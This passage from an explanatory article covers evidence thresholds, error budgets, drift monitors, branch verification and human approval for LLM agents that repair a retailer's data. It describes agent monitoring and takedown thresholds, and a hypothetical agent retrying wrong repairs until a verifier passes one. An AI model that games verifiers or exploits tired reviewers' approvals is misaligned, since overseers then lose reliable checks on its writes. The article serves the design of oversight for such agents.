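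These rules need trustworthy probabilities, which LLMs often don't give. An alternative is to let the system act only after it has collected evidence that acting is safe.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, take the example of a hospital that runs its own LLM and keeps updating it. The hospital allows at most a share α of released answers to fail a rule-based check. The system releases only answers whose confidence passes a threshold, and at first it treats all 15 possible thresholds as unsafe. For each one it bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is α or higher. Each answer that meets the threshold multiplies the capital by

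1 + λα if it passes the check, or 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails.

The stake λ depends only on earlier answers. If the failure rate is α or higher, the capital is an e-process and is unlikely to grow large, so large capital is evidence that the threshold is safe. The system uses the most permissive threshold with enough capital, and releases nothing if no threshold has enough.

With high probability, the share of failures among released answers then never exceeds α by more than a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data, but it assumes that the model and its confidence score are fixed before each result comes in, that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that a safe threshold stays safe or the system restarts its bets in time.

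The rule-based check also has to be reliable and to cover answers the system holds back. The method makes most sense when the check's results come after release, because if they came earlier, the hospital could block every failing answer. The retailer, for example, might learn whether a repair was right only from a supplier's invoice weeks later.

Stricter limits require many more answers before the system can approve a threshold. Suppose no answer above some threshold ever fails, and the system may wrongly approve an unsafe threshold at most 2.5% of the time. Approval then takes about 60 answers at a limit of 25%, 2,300 at 5% and 63,000 at 1%, using Khosravi and Huo's formula for the stake.

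In tests on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the failure share stayed within the limit in all 480 replayed streams. With limits of 5% to 25%, chosen separately for each set, the system released 29% to 72% of answers, but at 5% it released nothing on most sets. The failure share also stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in 100 runs with models that kept learning, and the system released at least half the answers.

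When Khosravi and Huo put the questions in deliberately difficult orders, the system again stayed within its limits, but it released nothing in 9 of 16 settings. The abstract's claim that it keeps acting in every setting is therefore wrong.

### A budget for wrong actions

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability, over all cases, that a system acts and is wrong. Three LLMs debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds past questions on which the models were similarly divided and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It then subtracts one allowance for differences between those questions and the new one, and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system answers. Otherwise the debate continues, and a question still unanswered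 after the fourth round goes to a person.

The budget for wrong actions has three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ is the chance that the calculated lower bound is too high, α is the error still allowed when the bound is right, and ε covers information lost by reducing a debate to a few numbers. In the tests δ was 3% and ε was 2%, so a budget of 15% left 10% for α, and the system could act only if the lower bound was at least 90%.

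The guarantee assumes that past and new questions are exchangeable, that the system uses only the debate so far, and that both the allowance for differences and ε are large enough. Wang and colleagues check the assumptions about the allowance and ε with tests that can refute but not prove them.

The table shows the share of questions the system answered on four of the six datasets.

| Budget for wrong actions | BBH | MMLU-Pro | ARC | LogiQA |
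|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 75% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 49% | 74% | 0% |
| 30% | 84% | 64% | 97% | 22% |
| Error rate if it always answered | 8% | 16% | 5% | 24% |

On the other two datasets, the system answered no questions at budgets up to 30%. Its rate of wrong answers never exceeded the budget, but this proves little because most of the budgets at which it answered any questions were higher than the error rate of always answering. The best evidence is from MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, where the system answered 30% of questions and was wrong on 0.6% of all questions.

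In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues chose budgets of 22% to 38% for these four datasets, all above the error rate the system would have if it answered every question. The system answered 28% to 84% of the questions. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to answer equally often, was about as accurate. The method's advantage is that it turns a stated budget into a threshold beforehand.

At a 10% budget, the system could never have acted, because that budget requires a lower bound of 95%. The allowance for chance is √(log(12/δ)/(2k)) for k similar questions, and the system used at most 512. With 512 questions the allowance is 7.7 percentage points, so even if every answer were correct, the lower bound would be only 92.3%. A deletion requires 99%, which would take about 30,000 similar cases without an error. A sharper formula that Wang and colleagues mention would reduce this to about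 1,600, before any allowance for differences between the cases.

Both papers tested their methods on answering questions rather than repairing data. The methods may be suitable for quarantining data or making suggestions to an engineer, but neither paper shows that a system can still act often under limits as strict as deletion requires.

### Separate thresholds for review and intervention

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose monitoring AI agents at financial institutions with a score that measures how far an agent's recent written reasoning has moved from an approved baseline. If the score is above a threshold t but no higher than 1.5t, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps running. If the score is above 1.5t, or the review stays open too long, the system takes the agent offline and blocks every agent that depends on it.

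Taking an agent offline and reviewing a problem arguably need different thresholds. If both used the same one, a low threshold would take sound agents offline too often, and a high one would delay the review of real problems.

The evidence so far is a simulation of 17 agents with artificial data. The ten unchanged agents all scored below t, and the seven altered ones scored between 3.3t and 8.3t. No agent scored in the review range, so the simulation didn't test what a second threshold adds. Narayanan and Nagaraj also don't give a false alarm rate for the upper threshold. An engineer could set both thresholds from costs instead.

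If nobody completes the review in time, their system intervenes. This is a reasonable default for a quarantine, because it limits the harm while people are away. But an agent should not delete data if its request to do so goes unanswered.

### Making a wrong write cheaper

Engineers can also make wrong writes less harmful, so the agent needs less evidence to act. Suppose the agent's deletions only hide rows for the first 30 days, and restoring them costs 20. A wrong deletion then costs 10,000 only if nobody notices it within those 30 days.

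| Wrong deletions that nobody notices in time | Average cost when wrong | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 99% | 99,900 |
| 10% | 1,018 | 91% | 10,170 |
| 1% | 120 | 55% | 1,197 |
| None | 20 | 17% | 200 |

If one wrong deletion in ten goes unnoticed, those cases account for almost all of the average harm from a wrong deletion. Making the restore command faster would barely reduce that harm, while a weekly comparison with payment records might reduce it a lot.

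A data branch lets the agent try a repair before it affects anyone. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) built a prototype on their company's lakehouse, a system that keeps database tables as files in cloud storage. The agent works on a branch, a separate version of the tables that starts with the same data as production. A verifier then checks the result, using a function written by the data's owner that returns true or false. If it returns true, the system can merge the changes into production, and people can still return to an earlier version afterwards. The owner can also withhold permission to merge, so that a person has to approve.

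The merge publishes all the changed tables at once. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, point out that lakehouses usually protect only individual tables. If a repair stops halfway, users may combine a new version of one table with an old version of another. At the retailer, corrected parcel weights could end up next to shipping costs calculated from the incorrect weights.

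On a branch, the agent can try a repair on weak evidence, because a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time. The strict threshold applies only to the merge, when the repair's effect on the data is already known.

Tagliabue and Greco tried the prototype on one simulated failure, in which two incompatible software packages crashed a pipeline. They say success varied greatly between models but give no success rates. GPT-5-mini failed, but production was unaffected. A crash is also an easy case because the failure is obvious. If weights switch from kilograms to grams, the pipeline keeps running, and the verifier can catch a bad repair only if whoever wrote the verifier thought to check the weights.

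The design by Eshun and colleagues, which they call "prescriptive, not empirical", has more layers but less evidence behind it. An agent may choose only from an approved list of actions, each with a risk level. In their example policy, the agent may retry a failed task up to five times a day per pipeline without asking. To reload part of a table, it needs a stated confidence of at least 0.8 and one person's approval. It may only recommend changes to a table's structure, and deletions always need a person.

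If the confidence were a true probability, a threshold of 0.8 would be right when a wrong reload does four times as much harm as leaving the fault. Eshun and colleagues don't derive the threshold from the harm each error does, and an LLM's stated confidence of 0.8 may be far from its actual chance of being right.

After each repair, a second agent reruns the checks that raised the alarm and watches the pipeline for a set time. The incident record notes whether a person confirmed the repair or only the checks did. Because a pipeline can recover by coincidence, the agent should rely less on past repairs that only the checks confirmed.

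Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a product that manages cloud services, has simpler limits. According to its documentation, the agent can't run delete commands. A person has to approve all other writes in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode the agent carries them out immediately. Sorting commands by name is a crude way to measure harm, because a command that gives someone new access rights counts as an ordinary write but could do more damage than many deletions.

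### Where rollback, checks and approval fail

A wrong write can do much more harm once the next system reads the table, because a rollback can't undo a stock order already placed from a wrong forecast. An agent with access to the read schedule can delay a doubtful merge until after the next read, provided the old data are safe to use for another day.

The cost of a wrong quarantine also depends on when it happens. It may be 5 on an ordinary day, but it could be 500 on the last Friday before Christmas, because the quarantine holds up so many orders. The agent would then need an 83% probability that the data is bad before quarantining it, instead of 5%. False alarms are also more likely on that day, so the average cost of a quarantine over the year underestimates the cost of a false alarm.

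Small errors can also do more harm together than they would separately. The monitor with a 1% false positive rate causes about 100 wrong quarantines a day. If an engineer needs ten minutes to release each batch, that is almost 17 hours of work a day. Batches start to wait overnight, and the loss from a wrong quarantine rises above 5.

One wrong repair can also set off others. If each write causes m further writes on average, one false alarm leads to 1/(1 − m) writes in total. The total is two writes when m is 0.5, ten when m is 0.9, and unlimited when m is 1 or more. Eshun and colleagues propose daily caps on automatic actions for this reason. A cap works even when nobody knows m, though it may also stop needed repairs.

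A verifier makes mistakes too. If it passes 95% of correct repairs and 10% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the agent's, a pass multiplies the odds that the repair is correct by 9.5. The verifier also rejects one correct repair in 20, and an agent may try something else after a rejection. If the agent tries ten different wrong repairs and the verifier evaluates each independently, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Engineers should limit the number of attempts or make the verifier stricter with each one.

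Human reviewers also make errors. If a careful reviewer approves 99% of right repairs and 2% of wrong ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a repair is right by about 50. If a tired reviewer approves 99% of right repairs and 90% of wrong ones, their approval multiplies the odds by only 1.1, which adds almost no evidence. Eshun and colleagues warn that people start to approve everything when an agent is usually right. They suggest that people take turns reviewing the automatic approvals and check a sample of the agent's diagnoses.

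Reviewers may also see only the evidence the agent selected. In an example in Microsoft's documentation, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m., and the engineer gets a short summary with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. An engineer who has just woken up will probably approve. To measure the problem, engineers can use a test copy of the data, slip repairs they know are wrong into the queue, and count how many get approved.

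### A policy for one agent

The retailer could combine the cost rule with error limits and give each kind of write its own error budget. The table assumes that a fault left in place costs 100, that a correctly quarantined batch still costs 10, and that one batch in 1,000 is faulty. The cost of 400 for a wrong overwrite assumes the agent has stored the original values. The row counts are for the bet on a 5% rate of invalid rows.

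| | Quarantine | Overwrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when wrong | 5 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Probability needed | 5% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 50 | 40,000 | 365 million |
| Invalid-row evidence | About 95 rows | About 256 rows | About 477 rows |
| Who decides | The agent | An engineer at first | An engineer |
| Way back | Release the batch | Restore the original values | Restore hidden rows within 30 days |

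The agent may quarantine up to 20 batches a day without asking. Beyond that, it only reports, and the engineers look for a common cause or raise the threshold. The engineers enter a higher cost in advance for days when holding orders is expensive, such as the last Friday before Christmas.

To overwrite values, the agent also needs to know the cause of the fault and have a source for the correct values outside the faulty column. It makes the change on a branch, the verifier gets at most two attempts, and an engineer approves the merge. After 119 overwrites of one kind without a mistake, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of such overwrites are right. They can then let the agent merge that kind by itself, if they trust that the reviews would have caught mistakes.

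For deletions, the cost rule alone would require a likelihood ratio of about one million. The 365 million comes from limiting the chance of any false deletion alarm to 1% a year. The agent may propose deletions only for exact duplicates, and it can't erase anything itself. After an engineer approves, the system hides the rows, and a separate job erases them 30 days later. If a batch is too small to provide enough evidence, it stays in quarantine until a person decides.

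Suppose a table's row count doubles overnight. The agent quarantines the new batch and finds that every order number in it occurs twice. On a branch, it removes one copy of each row, and the verifier compares the remaining orders with the payment provider's records. If they match, an engineer receives the proposal, the original rows and the payment totals. If the engineer finds that the order numbers repeat because the orders were shipped in two parcels, the rows aren't exact duplicates. The engineer then releases the batch, and the only loss to the retailer is a delay of a few hours.
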